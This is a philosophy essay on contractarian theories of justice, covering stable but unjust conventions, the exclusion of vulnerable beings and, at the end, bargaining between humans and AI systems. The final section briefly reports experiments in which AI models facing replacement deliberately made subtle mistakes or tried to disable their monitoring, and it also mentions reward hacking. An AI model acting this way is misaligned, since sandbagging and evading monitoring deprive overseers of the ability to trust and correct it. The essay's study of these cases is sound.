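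This is a fair challenge to other theories, and Prichard has little answer to it. He held that people simply see that they have obligations, which doesn't help much when someone claims not to see it. But even if Binmore is right, it doesn't follow that morality is a set of advantageous conventions. Mackie, whom Binmore admires, argued that ordinary moral judgments include a claim to objective authority, and concluded that the judgments are false. If Stanford and Poulin have described moral experience correctly, Mackie's conclusion fits Binmore's premises at least as well as the view that morality is a set of such conventions.

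Binmore could reply that people often talk successfully about things whose nature they misunderstand. Physicists found that a table is mostly empty space, and people went on calling tables solid. Perhaps people could also go on talking about right and wrong after learning that these are matters of convention. This seems possible for the small coordination problems that interest him most, such as who goes through a door first, because nobody feels cheated to learn that a different custom would have worked just as well.

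It is much less convincing for Eve's promise. Someone who thinks she should hand over the money can say that it was meant for the nephew, that she gave her word, and that the nephew will be £10,000 poorer if she breaks it. These are ordinary facts, which he can cite without believing in an authority built into the universe, and none of them is about Eve's advantage. Binmore can correctly point out that they will move Eve only if she already cares about such things. But people who do care about them treat them as reasons in their own right, and would still do so if they learned that keeping the promise would never benefit Eve.

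## Arrangements that are stable and benefit everyone but seem unjust

The greedy–modest mix in Skyrms's model wastes a third of the cake, so an identity theorist could say its only fault is that everyone would do better under another arrangement. A harder test for the theory is an arrangement that wastes nothing, benefits everyone who takes part and still seems unjust.

People drive on the left in Britain and Japan and on the right in France and the United States. Binmore models this as a game in which two drivers each get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. Both customs are equilibria, and everyone does better under either than with no custom, but neither is morally better than the other. Sweden didn't become more or less just when it switched from left to right in 1967. Driving on the right in London is wrong because it is likely to kill someone, a moral reason that doesn't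 depend on anything special about the left.

An identity theorist can reply that moral rules are the ones that settle conflicts of interest, and that drivers have no such conflict. This restriction is sensible, but it still includes cases where people care which custom they have. In another of Binmore's games, Adam and Eve lose each other in New York on their honeymoon, and each must choose between a boxing match and the ballet. If they both go to the boxing, Adam gets 2 and Eve gets 1. If they both go to the ballet, the payoffs are reversed, and if they go to different places, both get nothing. Suppose that in their society the husband's preference always decides. Eve then does best by going to the boxing, but she may still think the custom unfair, especially since they could average 1½ each by taking turns.

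### A custom between two groups

Suppose a town contains Greens and Blues, who are easy to tell apart and alike in every other way. People meet in pairs to divide a cake, and each demands a share, as in Skyrms's game. Two people of the same colour each demand half. When a Green meets a Blue, the Green demands 2/3 and the Blue demands 1/3.

Nobody can gain by departing from this custom alone. If a Blue demands more than 1/3 from a Green, such as half, or a Green demands more than 2/3 from a Blue, their demands add up to more than the whole cake and they get nothing. Anyone who demands less than the customary share gets less. Both sides do better than they would with no deal, and the outcome is Pareto-efficient because no cake is left over. The custom therefore meets the conditions in the identity claim. Most people would still call it unjust, since a Green gets twice as much as a Blue only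 because he is Green.

The custom is worse for the Blues if there are few of them. If people meet at random and half of them are Blue, Blues average 5/12 of a cake and Greens 7/12. If only a tenth are Blue, Blues average 0.35 and Greens about 0.52. Dividing every cake equally would then give each Blue another 0.15 and take less than 0.02 from each Green. A Blue can't do better by dealing only with other Blues, because she would have to turn down nine meetings in ten and would average 0.05.

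### Classes that arise by chance

Customs like this can develop without anyone intending them. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated 100 agents, half with one visible tag and half with another. The tags were unrelated to ability. Agents met in random pairs, and each demanded 30, 50 or 70 percent of some property. Each agent remembered what earlier opponents with each tag had demanded. It usually made the demand that would have earned the most against earlier opponents with the same tag as its current opponent, but one time in five it chose at random.

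The outcome depended on the starting point and on luck. In one run, agents came close to equal division both within and between the groups. In another, after 225 periods, agents divided equally within their own group, but one group demanded 70 percent from the other, which demanded 30. In a third, one group dominated the other in the same way, and the weaker group also did not settle on a norm among its own members. Axtell and colleagues describe this as "a divided underclass oppressed by a unified elite".

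No agent in the model threatens another or prefers its own group. Each asks for what is left after the demand it has learned to expect, so the weaker agents ask for 30 percent and the stronger ones for 70. Axtell and colleagues accept that outright coercion can also create class systems, so their model shows that classes could arise without it but doesn't show that historical classes did.

### Why the smaller group tends to get less

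When the two groups are the same size, chance decides which one comes out ahead. Bruner (2017) showed in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* that a difference in size can put the smaller group at a disadvantage, even if nobody is prejudiced and the groups are otherwise identical.

O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, explains this by how fast each group learns about the other. In a population of 18 Greens and 2 Blues, a Blue meets a Green in 18 of every 19 encounters, while a Green meets a Blue in only 2 of every 19. Blues therefore learn to deal with Greens nine times as fast as Greens learn to deal with Blues. O'Connor compares this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. The group that adapts slowly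 is in a similar position to the driver without a steering wheel, because the other group adapts to it before it has time to change.

Whether fast learning hurts depends on which demands people can make. Suppose people divide ten slices by demanding 4, 5 or 6, and everyone starts by choosing at random. Demanding 4 always succeeds. Demanding 5 succeeds two thirds of the time, for an average of 3.3, and demanding 6 succeeds a third of the time, for an average of 2. Fast learners soon settle on 4, and the slow learners later find that they can get 6. But if the possible demands are 2, 5 and 8, the averages are 2, 3.3 and 2.7. The high demand then does better than the low one, so fast learning can help.

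O'Connor's simulations follow this pattern. The larger group had the advantage when the lowest possible demand was 3, 4 or 4.5 out of 10, and the smaller group had a slight advantage when it was 1 or 2. With demands of 4.5, 5 and 5.5, the larger group was nearly certain to get the larger share at some settings. With demands of 3, 5 and 7, which are closer to the Greens' and Blues' custom, a group making up nine tenths of the population ended up demanding 7 in about 20 percent of runs. That rose to about 85 percent as O'Connor made people more likely to demand 7 from the first stranger they met. Dislike of risk also hurt the smaller group, because it made a small but certain share more attractive. Existing norms that favoured the majority hurt the smaller group too.

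Threats can change these results. *Red Queen and Red King Effects in Cultural Agent-Based Modeling* (2022) reports that when bargainers can coerce each other, majorities do better if conflict is damaging and minorities do better if it isn't.

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage*, tested the prediction on 112 people in 14 trials of repeated bargaining and reported statistically significant results. The evidence is useful but comes from a small number of groups in an artificial setting. O'Connor told Nautilus, in *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power*, that it takes "almost nothing in a model to get inequity", but answered "maybe" when asked whether the models describe the real world. She added that bias and discrimination still matter.

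### Rawls and Barry on bargaining power

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite described two musicians in neighbouring flats, Luke, who plays the piano, and Matthew, who plays the trumpet. Each would most like to play while the other is silent. But Luke would rather have silence than both playing at once, while Matthew would rather both play. Braithwaite used game theory to divide the evenings between them and gave Matthew more than half, because a breakdown in their negotiations would hurt him less. Rawls responded in *A Theory of Justice* with his best-known complaint about bargaining theories of justice, that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a principle of justice. He thought that principles of justice had to rank people's claims by something other than their power to intimidate each other.

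In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the political philosopher Brian Barry drew on cases like this to develop a general contrast between two views of justice. If justice is mutual advantage, just terms are the ones people would accept in pursuit of their own interests, given what each could get without an agreement. Those who would lose less by walking away get more, and people keep to the terms out of self-interest. If justice is impartiality, just terms are the ones people could reasonably accept whatever their bargaining strength, and people keep to them because they want to be able to defend their conduct to others. This is close to the distinction between contractarianism and contractualism. Barry argued that people usually think justice matters most when power is very unequal, which is when mutual advantage protects the weaker party least.

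The Greens have no threat advantage over the Blues, since both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution and Gauthier's 1986 rule would therefore give each side half. The Greens get more only because everyone expects them to. This is a harder case for the identity claim than Braithwaite's musicians, because it shows that an unjust custom can be in equilibrium even when neither side started with more power.

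The custom clearly fails Barry's impartial test. A Green who had to justify it to a Blue could say only that he is Green and that people are used to the custom, which gives her no reason to think she should have the smaller share. But the test assumes that the Green owes her a justification, and contractarians hope to explain morality without assuming this.

### Adding a condition

An identity theorist could say that only some mutually advantageous equilibria count as moral, and use one of Gauthier's conditions to exclude the rest.

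The Lockean proviso, which forbids bettering one's position by worsening another's, doesn't clearly exclude the custom. A Blue who meets a Green gets a third of the cake, and she would get none if he weren't there, so he makes her better off. But if there were no Greens at all, she would meet only Blues and would get half the cake each time. Whether the custom violates the proviso therefore depends on whether one imagines a single Green absent or all of them. If only Greens could bake and only Blues could grow wheat, the Blues would get nothing without the Greens, and the custom would satisfy the proviso either way.

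Requiring symmetry works better, because the Greens and Blues are in identical positions and would have to get equal shares, which rules out the custom. But a Green who gets 2/3 has no self-interested reason to accept symmetry. Thoma argued that people deliberating about all their institutions at once would have to treat each other symmetrically. The Greens and Blues, however, already have a custom, and each of them has to decide what to demand while the others follow it.

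Symmetry also becomes less useful once the custom has lasted for a while. Suppose the Greens have used their larger shares to buy equipment with which each can make a third of a cake alone, while a Blue still gets nothing without a deal. If *g* is the Green's share and *b* the Blue's, the Nash solution now maximizes (*g* − 1/3) × *b*. Since *g* + *b* = 1, the product is largest when *g* is 2/3 and *b* is 1/3. A bargaining rule that satisfies symmetry now gives the customary split, because the custom has given the Greens more bargaining power. A theorist could ignore advantages gained through unfair customs, but would then need a way to tell which customs were unfair.

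Either condition changes the identity claim, because morality would then consist only of the mutually advantageous arrangements that agents have reason to keep and that also meet a standard of fairness. This may well be a better theory, but the Greens' self-interest doesn't supply that standard, so the theory needs another source for it.

### Calling the custom moral

Binmore accepts that stable customs are all the morality there is, and explains complaints about them as wishes for a different custom. At the end of his lecture on fairness, he suggests that a campaign against slavery would have been pointless in the ancient world, since even Aristotle believed that nature had made barbarians slaves. He advises reformers to find out which social contracts they could bring about before asking which would be best. He hopes for a better society himself, but says that neither he nor anyone else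 has moral authority for such hopes. If enough people near the levers of power share a wish, they can change the social contract "just because that is what we want to do".

On this view, a Blue who calls the custom unjust wants a different equilibrium. She may be able to bring it about, but she hasn't found a moral mistake in the present one. This view keeps the identity claim and makes sense of Binmore's point that people won't accept a reform as fair if its results seem unfair by the standards they are used to. The Greens and Blues learned their standards under the custom.

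*David Gauthiers kontraktualistische Moralbegründung*, a German paper on Gauthier's theory, also defends accepting unwelcome conclusions. It argues that even an improved contractarian theory can't avoid every counter-intuitive result, and gives slave societies as a case where Gauthier's theory produces such results. According to the paper, whether people should accept them depends on whether all practical reasons come from an agent's own ends and on how morality is related to those reasons. This is right in that a strong enough argument about reasons could justify giving up a strong intuition about a case. But Eve's secret promise is already a reason to doubt that all moral reasons come from the agent's own ends.

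Binmore also confuses whether slavery was unjust with whether an abolitionist could have ended it. An abolitionist in ancient Athens might have achieved nothing, but a doctor in 1800 couldn't cure tuberculosis either, and his patients were still ill. Binmore could answer that illness is a fact about the body, whereas there was no comparable fact about justice for the abolitionist to notice. But he would still need to establish that, and the failure of premature reforms doesn't support it.

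Disapproving of a custom is also different from wanting to replace it. A Green can admit that the custom is unfair and still hope that it lasts, because he likes having more cake. He may be selfish, but he isn't contradicting himself. Another Green might want the custom changed so that he gets three quarters of the cake. He and the Blue both want a different equilibrium, and on Binmore's account neither wish has more authority. Binmore would accept this, but most people would think that only the Blue has a complaint.

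Mutual advantage also cannot explain why equal division would be an improvement. The present custom is efficient, so the Blues can gain only if the Greens lose. People who used their power to introduce equal division would impose a loss on the Greens, and they would need a reason other than mutual advantage to think they were making the town more just.

Someone can explain a custom as an agreement or an equilibrium without approving of it. Cudd and Eftekhari describe how Carole Pateman and Charles Mills interpret the social contract as a set of historical agreements to establish and maintain male dominance and white supremacy. Pateman and Mills can use the contract both to explain these systems and to condemn them because they don't equate justice with whatever people have agreed to.

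### Whether unequal customs are less stable

An identity theorist might hope that unjust customs eventually collapse, so that only fair ones count as stable in the long run. The models give this some support. Young found that equal division prevails in the very long run, and Axtell and colleagues report that this also holds between two groups if memories are long enough and populations large enough.

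A class system may take too long to give way to equal division for the eventual change to matter. Axtell and colleagues didn't measure how long the change takes, because it was too rare to study systematically even with only ten agents in each group. O'Connor's models are even less encouraging. Letting people sometimes make mistakes, so that a population could move from one custom to another, left the results much the same. When the low demand was fairly high, the larger group spent more of its time demanding the larger share.

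Real people may be less patient with inequality than simulated ones. Barr, Hochleitner and Sonderegger (2024), in *Does increasing inequality threaten social stability?*, had two groups play a coordination game for 100 periods. In each period, a member of one group was paired with a member of the other, and both earned money only if they chose different actions, one of which paid more. During the first 50 periods, conventions emerged in which one group regularly took the better-paid action. The researchers then changed the difference in pay between the two actions. Greater inequality made the conventions less stable, and members of the disadvantaged group were the first to stop cooperating.

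Barr and colleagues explain this with a model in which people dislike getting less than their partners. The parameter *θ* measures how strongly a Blue dislikes this. If she accepts 1/3 while a Green gets 2/3, her share is worth 1/3 − *θ*/3 to her. If she refuses, both get nothing, so she has no reason to accept when *θ* is 1 or more. That threshold would fall to 1/2 if the custom gave her 1/4, and to 1/8 if it gave her 1/10.

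This is the best evidence for the stability reply, because the worst customs would provoke the most resistance. But if Blues got 45 percent and Greens 55, a Blue would refuse only if her *θ* was at least 4.5, and the model assumes that nobody's is above 4. A small penalty for being Blue would therefore be stable, though it would be unjust for the same reason as a large one. In the experiment, a sudden increase in inequality was also more destabilising than a gradual one. If only stable customs are moral, the Greens could make a larger share for themselves moral by increasing it slowly.

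How long a custom lasts also depends on whether the people who lose by it can act together. If more than a quarter of Blues demanded half, a Green would do better by demanding half too, because half a cake in every encounter with a Blue is worth more than 2/3 of a cake in fewer than three quarters of them. So the Blues could end the custom with a fairly small strike. But strikers would get nothing from the Greens until the Greens gave way, so each Blue would prefer to let others strike. The Greens could make a strike less likely, and the custom more stable, by forbidding Blues to hold meetings, but nobody would think this made the custom more just.

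## People and animals who have nothing to offer

The Blues get a third of the cake because a Green gets nothing without a Blue's agreement. Someone whose agreement nobody needs lacks even that protection. If moral duties come only from arrangements that benefit everyone involved, it is hard to see why anyone should owe anything to a person or animal that can neither help nor hurt others.

### Hume's weak creatures

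In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak in body and mind ever to "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would bind people to treat them gently, but that justice wouldn't restrain people at all. The creatures could own nothing, because they would have to give up whatever humans wanted. For Hume, rules of justice exist because they are useful, and people with such secure power would gain nothing by accepting limits on it.

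Hume says this is plainly the position of animals. He adds that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with regard to them, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. He seems to think the Europeans were mistaken, but he doesn't say how. If their only mistake was to overestimate their strength, better-armed settlers could have done the same things without injustice. He also says that men acting together are strong enough to deny women all property, but that women's charm usually breaks up the alliance. This makes a woman's claim to justice depend on whether men enjoy her company.

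### The exclusion argument

Critics use Hume's example to argue against the identity claim. If people have duties only under mutually beneficial arrangements, then nobody owes anything to beings that can neither help nor harm the rest, because nobody gains by making an arrangement with them. Hume avoids this conclusion because he thinks people also have duties of humanity, but an identity theorist has no second source of duties.

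Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, argues that contractarianism excludes animals and infants because they lack power, not because they can't sign a contract. Modern contractarians use a hypothetical agreement, so they can ask what a being would accept if it were able to consent. But others have a reason to make terms only with beings that can provide something they want or do something they fear. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, adds that a person needn't be completely helpless to be left out. She can be excluded if the others would give up more by including her than she contributes.

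A few animals may pass this test. Eggers points out that horses treat people who look after them differently from people who don't, which gives an owner a reason to treat a horse well. But that reason weakens when the horse is too old to carry a rider, and a farmer can get meat from a pig without its cooperation. Most wild animals can offer people even less.

Most disabled people can contribute, and whether an impairment stops someone from working often depends on her surroundings. As Eriksson says, a person who can't walk is disabled in a society full of stairs, but not in one with plenty of ramps. The exclusion argument applies to people who would still need more than they could produce in any society the others would find worthwhile to build.

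People born in 2300 may be richer and cleverer than anyone alive today, but they will have no way to punish people living now for using up resources or leaving poisons behind, or to reward them for restraint.

Gauthier accepts much of this. He says that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality" (quoted by Sugden (2019) in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*). *David Gauthiers kontraktualistische Moralbegründung* gives the protection of animals as another case where his theory has counter-intuitive results. According to Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, Gauthier answers such complaints by asking what weight moral intuitions can have if morality is to fit within rational choice. This answer is consistent, but to accept it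 people would have to give up their belief that starving a disabled child would wrong her, which most hold more firmly than any theory of rationality.

### Buchanan, Kittay and Nussbaum

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that people's basic rights can't depend on their power to help or harm others. He also points out that who can contribute depends partly on which form of cooperation a society adopts. A man who can barely read may do well in a farming village but find no work in a city of offices. If the able choose the economy that suits them best and exclude whoever can't keep up, they have in effect decided who will be disabled. A theorist who holds that only contributors have moral claims can't object to that choice on behalf of the people it excludes.

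Eva Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) extends the criticism to carers. According to Cudd and Eftekhari, she argues that contractarians leave out dependants and tend to underestimate their carers' needs. A mother caring for a severely disabled son has less time to earn money and can't easily walk away from a bad bargain, so she may get poor terms even though she can contribute.

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that contract theorists conflate the question of who makes the rules with the question of whom the rules are for. Infants can't help draft a law, but a law can still protect them for their own sake. She applies this argument to disabled people, animals and people in poor countries.

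A contractarian could reply that he has good reason to treat Nussbaum's questions as one, since he can't see why a powerful person would comply with rules that protect only others. All three critics assume that the excluded have claims, and none offers an egoist a selfish reason to respect them. But this doesn't defeat the criticism, because nobody has shown that a moral claim needs such a reason. To keep both his theory and the ordinary view, a contractarian has to show that the excluded would get protection after all.

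### Being loved by someone who bargains

Cudd and Eftekhari describe an example by the philosopher Andrew Cohen. Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she recognises that his dog, Rosko, has moral standing. She agrees. Cohen says that if she later hurts Rosko, she violates a duty to the dog as well as one to Bob.

Parents could protect a disabled child in the same way, and grandparents could protect descendants they expect to meet. But Julia Tanner objects that such protection depends on what the bargainers happen to care about. People may insist on protecting dogs and forget about rats. They may also drop an animal's protection when it conflicts with something they want more. Eriksson similarly points out that a disabled woman may outlive her parents and have nobody else who loves her.

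Bob may also have to give Jane apples to keep Rosko safe. If he would give up two crates to protect the dog, Jane can threaten the dog and ask for the crates. The Lockean proviso might forbid this, but only if hurting Rosko counts as making Bob worse off, and Gauthier excludes such concern for others from the bargain. Without the proviso, people who love someone helpless would get worse terms than people who love nobody, which is close to Kittay's complaint.

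Jane probably doesn't owe anything to Rosko himself. If Bob gets tired of the dog, he and Jane can agree to cancel the clause, and Cohen's account gives Rosko no ground for complaint. Jane seems to owe the duty to Bob, since he can cancel it whenever he likes.

### Insurance against becoming dependent

A healthy person might have a stroke tomorrow, so she has a selfish reason to support a scheme that looks after people who become disabled. The philosopher Lawrence Becker proposes social insurance along these lines, with a dignified standard of care for anyone who needs it. He combines it with rehabilitation for people who could then contribute.

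Insurance works well for people who might fall ill or grow frail, and they are owed its protection because they have paid for it. It works less well for people who need care from birth. Suppose that in every hundred people, one was born needing lifelong care and two will come to need it as adults. If care costs £48,500 a year per person, the other 97 must each pay £1,000 a year to cover the two and another £500 to cover the one. A healthy adult may gladly pay the £1,000, because she could turn out to be one of the two. She gets nothing for the £500, because she already knows she wasn't born needing care.

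Cudd and Eftekhari make this objection in general terms. The scheme requires everyone to pay the same premium without knowing their own condition, and a contractarian can't easily justify keeping healthy people ignorant of their health. A contractualist, they say, could argue that nobody could reasonably reject such terms.

Becker's defenders could point out that healthy adults may have disabled children and might want insurance against that. This would protect many people disabled from birth, but through their parents' concern, and the parents would hold the claim on the scheme. It wouldn't cover a child whose parents had refused to join. Animals and distant generations get nothing from insurance, because no living adult risks becoming one of them.

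### A chain of generations

Gauthier suggests in *Morals by Agreement* that cooperation can link distant generations because neighbouring ones overlap. People agree terms with their elders knowing that they will later have to agree terms with younger people.

Suppose each generation inherits a forest and could fell it in old age for a gain of 2. The young care for the old only if the forest is still standing. Providing this care reduces their own payoff by 1 but is worth 3 to the old, so the old do better to keep the trees. When the young grow old, they face the same choice and want care from the next generation, so the forest can survive indefinitely even if nobody is concerned about people who don't yet exist.

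This answer works well for assets that each generation can see and wants to inherit, but much less well for delayed harms. Suppose people bury waste that will leak in eight generations' time. The victims can penalise only the generation just before them, which might foresee this and make demands of its own elders, and so on back to the people who buried the waste. This chain breaks if any generation loses the record of where the waste is. Even if the chain holds, but each generation gives its successors' demands only half the weight of its own burdens, a harm of 256 to the victims counts as a harm of 1 to the people burying the waste.

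The chain therefore protects distant people's interests only as far as a long series of other people's bargains preserves them. Each generation owes its duties to the next one, so the people living near the waste have no claim of their own against whoever buried it.

### Trust as a contribution

Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis deny that dependent people have nothing to offer. They argue that a contract needn't be a contest between opponents. People gain most from cooperation when they can rely on each other, and widespread trust spares them the work of enforcing agreements. A disabled person who depends on carers can decide to put aside her fear of neglect or betrayal, which helps create a climate of trust that benefits everyone.

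If this works, she has earned her protection and is owed it like any other contributor. But Eriksson doubts that the others gain as much from the extra trust as they give up by providing the care. She also points out that able-bodied people can trust each other too, and that disabled people vary as much as anyone in how much goodwill they show. Some people have such severe cognitive disabilities that they can't decide to trust anybody. A person whose carers have mistreated her may have good reason to be suspicious, and it would be perverse if this weakened her claim to better care.

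Other philosophers count obeying the law as a contribution, which almost anyone can make. Eriksson replies that if someone is too weak to do much damage, the others have no reason to reward her for keeping the peace. They could promise to leave her in peace in return, but she also needs food.

### Vanderschraaf's game

Vanderschraaf (2011) gives the most developed reply in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*. He argues that the exclusion argument depends on a Contribution Requirement, the assumption that only people who contribute to the benefits of cooperation can share in them. He thinks a theory of justice as mutual advantage can drop this assumption, and he uses a repeated game to show how.

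In the game Eriksson describes, each round pairs the players at random and gives them roles. A provider has a good to divide. If his partner is active, he offers her a share, and she can accept it or destroy the whole good. If she is inactive, she can do nothing and gets whatever he gives her. Active players are sometimes providers and sometimes recipients, and everyone is inactive at times.

Without a convention about guilt, a provider could safely keep everything when his partner is inactive. Under the convention, all players start out innocent. A provider must give half to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one, and he becomes guilty if he gives an innocent partner less than half. Active recipients refuse anything a guilty provider offers. So a provider who cheats an inactive partner gains half a good today, but other players will later give him nothing and destroy much of what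 he produces by refusing his offers. If the players meet often enough, sharing with everyone is an equilibrium. Somebody who is inactive all her life never has the chance to cheat, so she stays innocent and keeps receiving half.

Vanderschraaf considers a contributor who meets only inactive partners whenever he is a provider. This man still does better under a rule of sharing with everyone than under a rule of sharing only with active people, provided he is inactive himself for more than 0.2929 of the time. A simple calculation gives the same figure. Suppose he is always either a provider with an inactive partner or inactive himself, and that half the good is worth 1/√2 of the whole to him, or about 0.71, because the first mouthfuls matter most. If everyone shares, he gets 0.71 in every round. If providers share only with active people, he gets 1 when he provides and 0 when he is inactive,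 for an average of 1 − *α*, where *α* is the fraction of time he spends inactive. He prefers sharing when

*α* > 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.2929.

Eriksson objects that the contributors have a third option. They could share with people who are temporarily inactive and exclude those who are permanently inactive, who are usually easy to identify. That would divide the same goods among fewer people, so the contributors would all do better.

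This is easy to check in Sugden's simpler version of the game, which he bases on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. Workers collected money for a sick colleague, and anyone who failed to contribute lost his good standing, and with it his right to receive help, until he next contributed. Suppose one of ten workers, chosen at random, falls sick each week. Each contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the sick worker. Dan, one of the ten, falls sick as often as the others but can never contribute.

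If the rule always treats Dan as in good standing, each of the other nine receives 24 one week in ten and pays 1 in the other nine weeks, for an average gain of 1.5 a week. A worker who refuses to help Dan saves 1 but has a one-in-ten chance of losing 24 the following week, so he should pay if the scheme is likely to continue. But if the rule gives Dan no standing, nobody loses anything by ignoring him, and each of the nine gains an average of 1.6 a week. Both rules are equilibria, and both are better for the nine than having no scheme.

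The nine would choose to exclude Dan if they cared only about their own gains. If Dan's losses count too, each rule makes some people better off only by making others worse off, so mutual advantage doesn't favour excluding him. The theory was supposed to settle whether his losses count. Eriksson concludes that a theorist can include people like Dan only by adding a moral assumption. She notes that Vanderschraaf himself criticises Gauthier for building moral assumptions into his starting point.

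Van Schoelandt separates three objections: that a system of mutual advantage can't protect vulnerable people, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf's game refutes the first. Van Schoelandt accepts that mutual advantage theorists can't offer a guarantee, and says they must argue that it is too much to ask. This would be easier to accept if the theory at least implied that a society that left Dan out was unjust, but on the identity claim, either rule would be just wherever people followed it.

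Vanderschraaf worries about the opposite problem, that his theory may include too much. Without the Contribution Requirement, he says, a society based on mutual advantage might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures. A convention of this kind could protect almost anything. If villagers refused to help anyone who had cut a branch from a sacred tree, each of them would have a selfish reason to leave the tree alone, but they wouldn't owe it anything. Dan differs from the tree because his life can go well or badly, yet this difference doesn't help make the convention stable. Van Schoelandt sets aside whether vulnerable people are themselves owed justice, and notes that some critics would object even to a system that gave them its benefits for other reasons.

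### Morality with more than one part

Sugden doubts that the workers' relationship with Dan is mutually advantageous. Two farmers might start helping each other out of self-interest, but neither would agree to such an arrangement with someone who could never help. He thinks people include Dan because they extend a familiar rule, from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can", or because leaving him out would be inhumane. Once they include him, self-interest can keep the rule going.

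On Sugden's reading of Hume's *Treatise*, duties of humanity can be as strict as duties of justice, though different feelings produce them. Hume says that a father has a duty to care for his children and a rich man a duty to help the destitute. The law in Hume's Britain also made parishes support their poor from local property taxes. This reading makes Hume's position much less harsh than the passage about the weak creatures suggests. In that passage, though, humanity gives the creatures kindness but not property. A disabled woman with only that protection could count on a meal, but not on keeping her house if a stronger neighbour wanted it.

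Moehler also treats contractarianism as one part of moral theory. He recommends it for people who have no common moral ground but share some larger goal, such as lasting peace. People who share moral ideals can use them to justify further rules, as conventionalists and contractualists do. If they all believe that disabled people matter in their own right, they can adopt rules that protect disabled people, whether or not those rules benefit anyone else.

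This is the most plausible way to keep the contractarian's insights about cooperation without denying that Dan has a claim. But it gives up the identity claim, because it allows moral duties that don't come from mutual advantage. It also leaves excluded beings least protected where people disagree about whether they matter. If half the people in a country think fish suffering is important and the other half don't, the two sides can still bargain over fishing rules for the sake of peace, but the fish will get only the protection that the first half is willing to make concessions for.

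## Whether humans and AI systems could rely on agreements with each other

People may one day need to agree on terms of peace with AI systems that share none of their moral ideals. Moehler thinks contractarianism suits this kind of case. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that advanced systems will probably pursue goals their makers didn't intend, and that people might be safer if such systems could gain from dealing with them peacefully. This would work only if each side had some reason to expect the other to keep its agreements.

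### What a party to a bargain needs

In these theories, the parties to an agreement need different goals, since otherwise they have nothing to bargain about. Both must be able to gain from dealing with each other, and each needs some reason to expect the other to keep the agreement. These conditions assume little about a party's inner life and don't require consciousness. Salib and Goldstein use "goal" to mean only that a system's actions tend to bring about some states of the world rather than others.

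It is disputable whether present AI systems have goals of their own. Developers reward behaviour they like during training rather than writing goals into a system, and the system may learn something else that earned the same rewards. One system, rewarded for hitting balloons along the course of a boat race, learned to circle in a lagoon hitting them instead of finishing. Salib and Goldstein also cite experiments in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some responded by making subtle mistakes on purpose or trying to disable their monitoring. But one of these studies looked at how models pursue objectives they find in their instructions. That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a system can pursue a goal somebody has just given it without having any lasting aims to bring to a bargain.

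It is also unclear who the AI party to an agreement would be. A developer can run many copies of one model, and anyone who lends money to one copy needs to know whether another copy will repay the loan. Salib and Goldstein leave this question open, but suggest treating copies as a single decision-maker if they have the same goals and can coordinate.

Whether each side has reason to bargain also depends on the balance of power. People have no need to bargain with a system they can reliably control, just as Hume's humans had no need to with his weak creatures. A system that could overpower humanity without risk might have no need to bargain with people. Salib and Goldstein focus mainly on systems between these extremes. They think today's systems are still too weak to be in that range; for example, people could turn GPT-4 off instantly. But GPT-4 is an old model, and they also report that in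 April 2026 Anthropic judged a model called Mythos too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

### Programs that read each other's code

Gauthier's constrained maximizers must be able to tell, at least roughly, what sort of agent they are dealing with. Computer programs can be much easier to inspect than people. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives as an example of game theory better suited to machines.

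Suppose Adam and Eve play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each submits a program that can read the other program's text and makes the choice for its owner. Adam's program cooperates if Eve's is word-for-word identical and defects otherwise. If Eve submits the same program, both cooperate and each gets 2. Otherwise, Adam's program defects and she gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching from the shared program, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. Adam can't cheat at the last moment because he has already left the choice to his program.

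This resembles Danielson's simulated agents, and Binmore's objection to Gauthier doesn't apply, because the players are choosing programs instead of moves.

The word-for-word test is fragile, because one extra space in Eve's program would end the cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld has proposed a sturdier program that runs the other program to find out what it will do. To stop two such programs from running each other forever, each might cooperate outright one time in a hundred, and otherwise run the other and copy its choice. When two of them play each other, the chain of runs ends after about a hundred steps on average, and both cooperate. A program that always defected against one of them would get 3 one time in a hundred and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.02.

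Readable programs don't guarantee fair terms. Adam could submit a program that defects at random a third of the time and punishes Eve's program unless it always cooperates. Eve would still do better to accept, averaging 1⅓ instead of the 1 she would get by refusing. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that transparency can encourage dangerous commitments as well as prevent them, since a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw away his steering wheel if the other driver can see him do it.

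### Reading a trained network

People can't inspect today's leading AI systems in this way. These systems are neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers adjusted by training. Someone who has all the numbers can run the network, but can't just read them to learn what it would do in a new situation. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that publishing the source code of an automated decision process often isn't enough to show the process is fair, because code is hard to analyse. A trained network is even harder to analyse, since nobody wrote the rules it follows. According to Salib and Goldstein, nobody knows how to check what goals an actual system has.

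People can still run the system and see what happens, as Oesterheld's program does. In one respect this is easier than testing a person, because researchers can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times without it remembering earlier trials. If it kept its agreement in all 300 of 300 independent trials, they could be about 95 percent confident that it would break the agreement less than 1 percent of the time under the same conditions.

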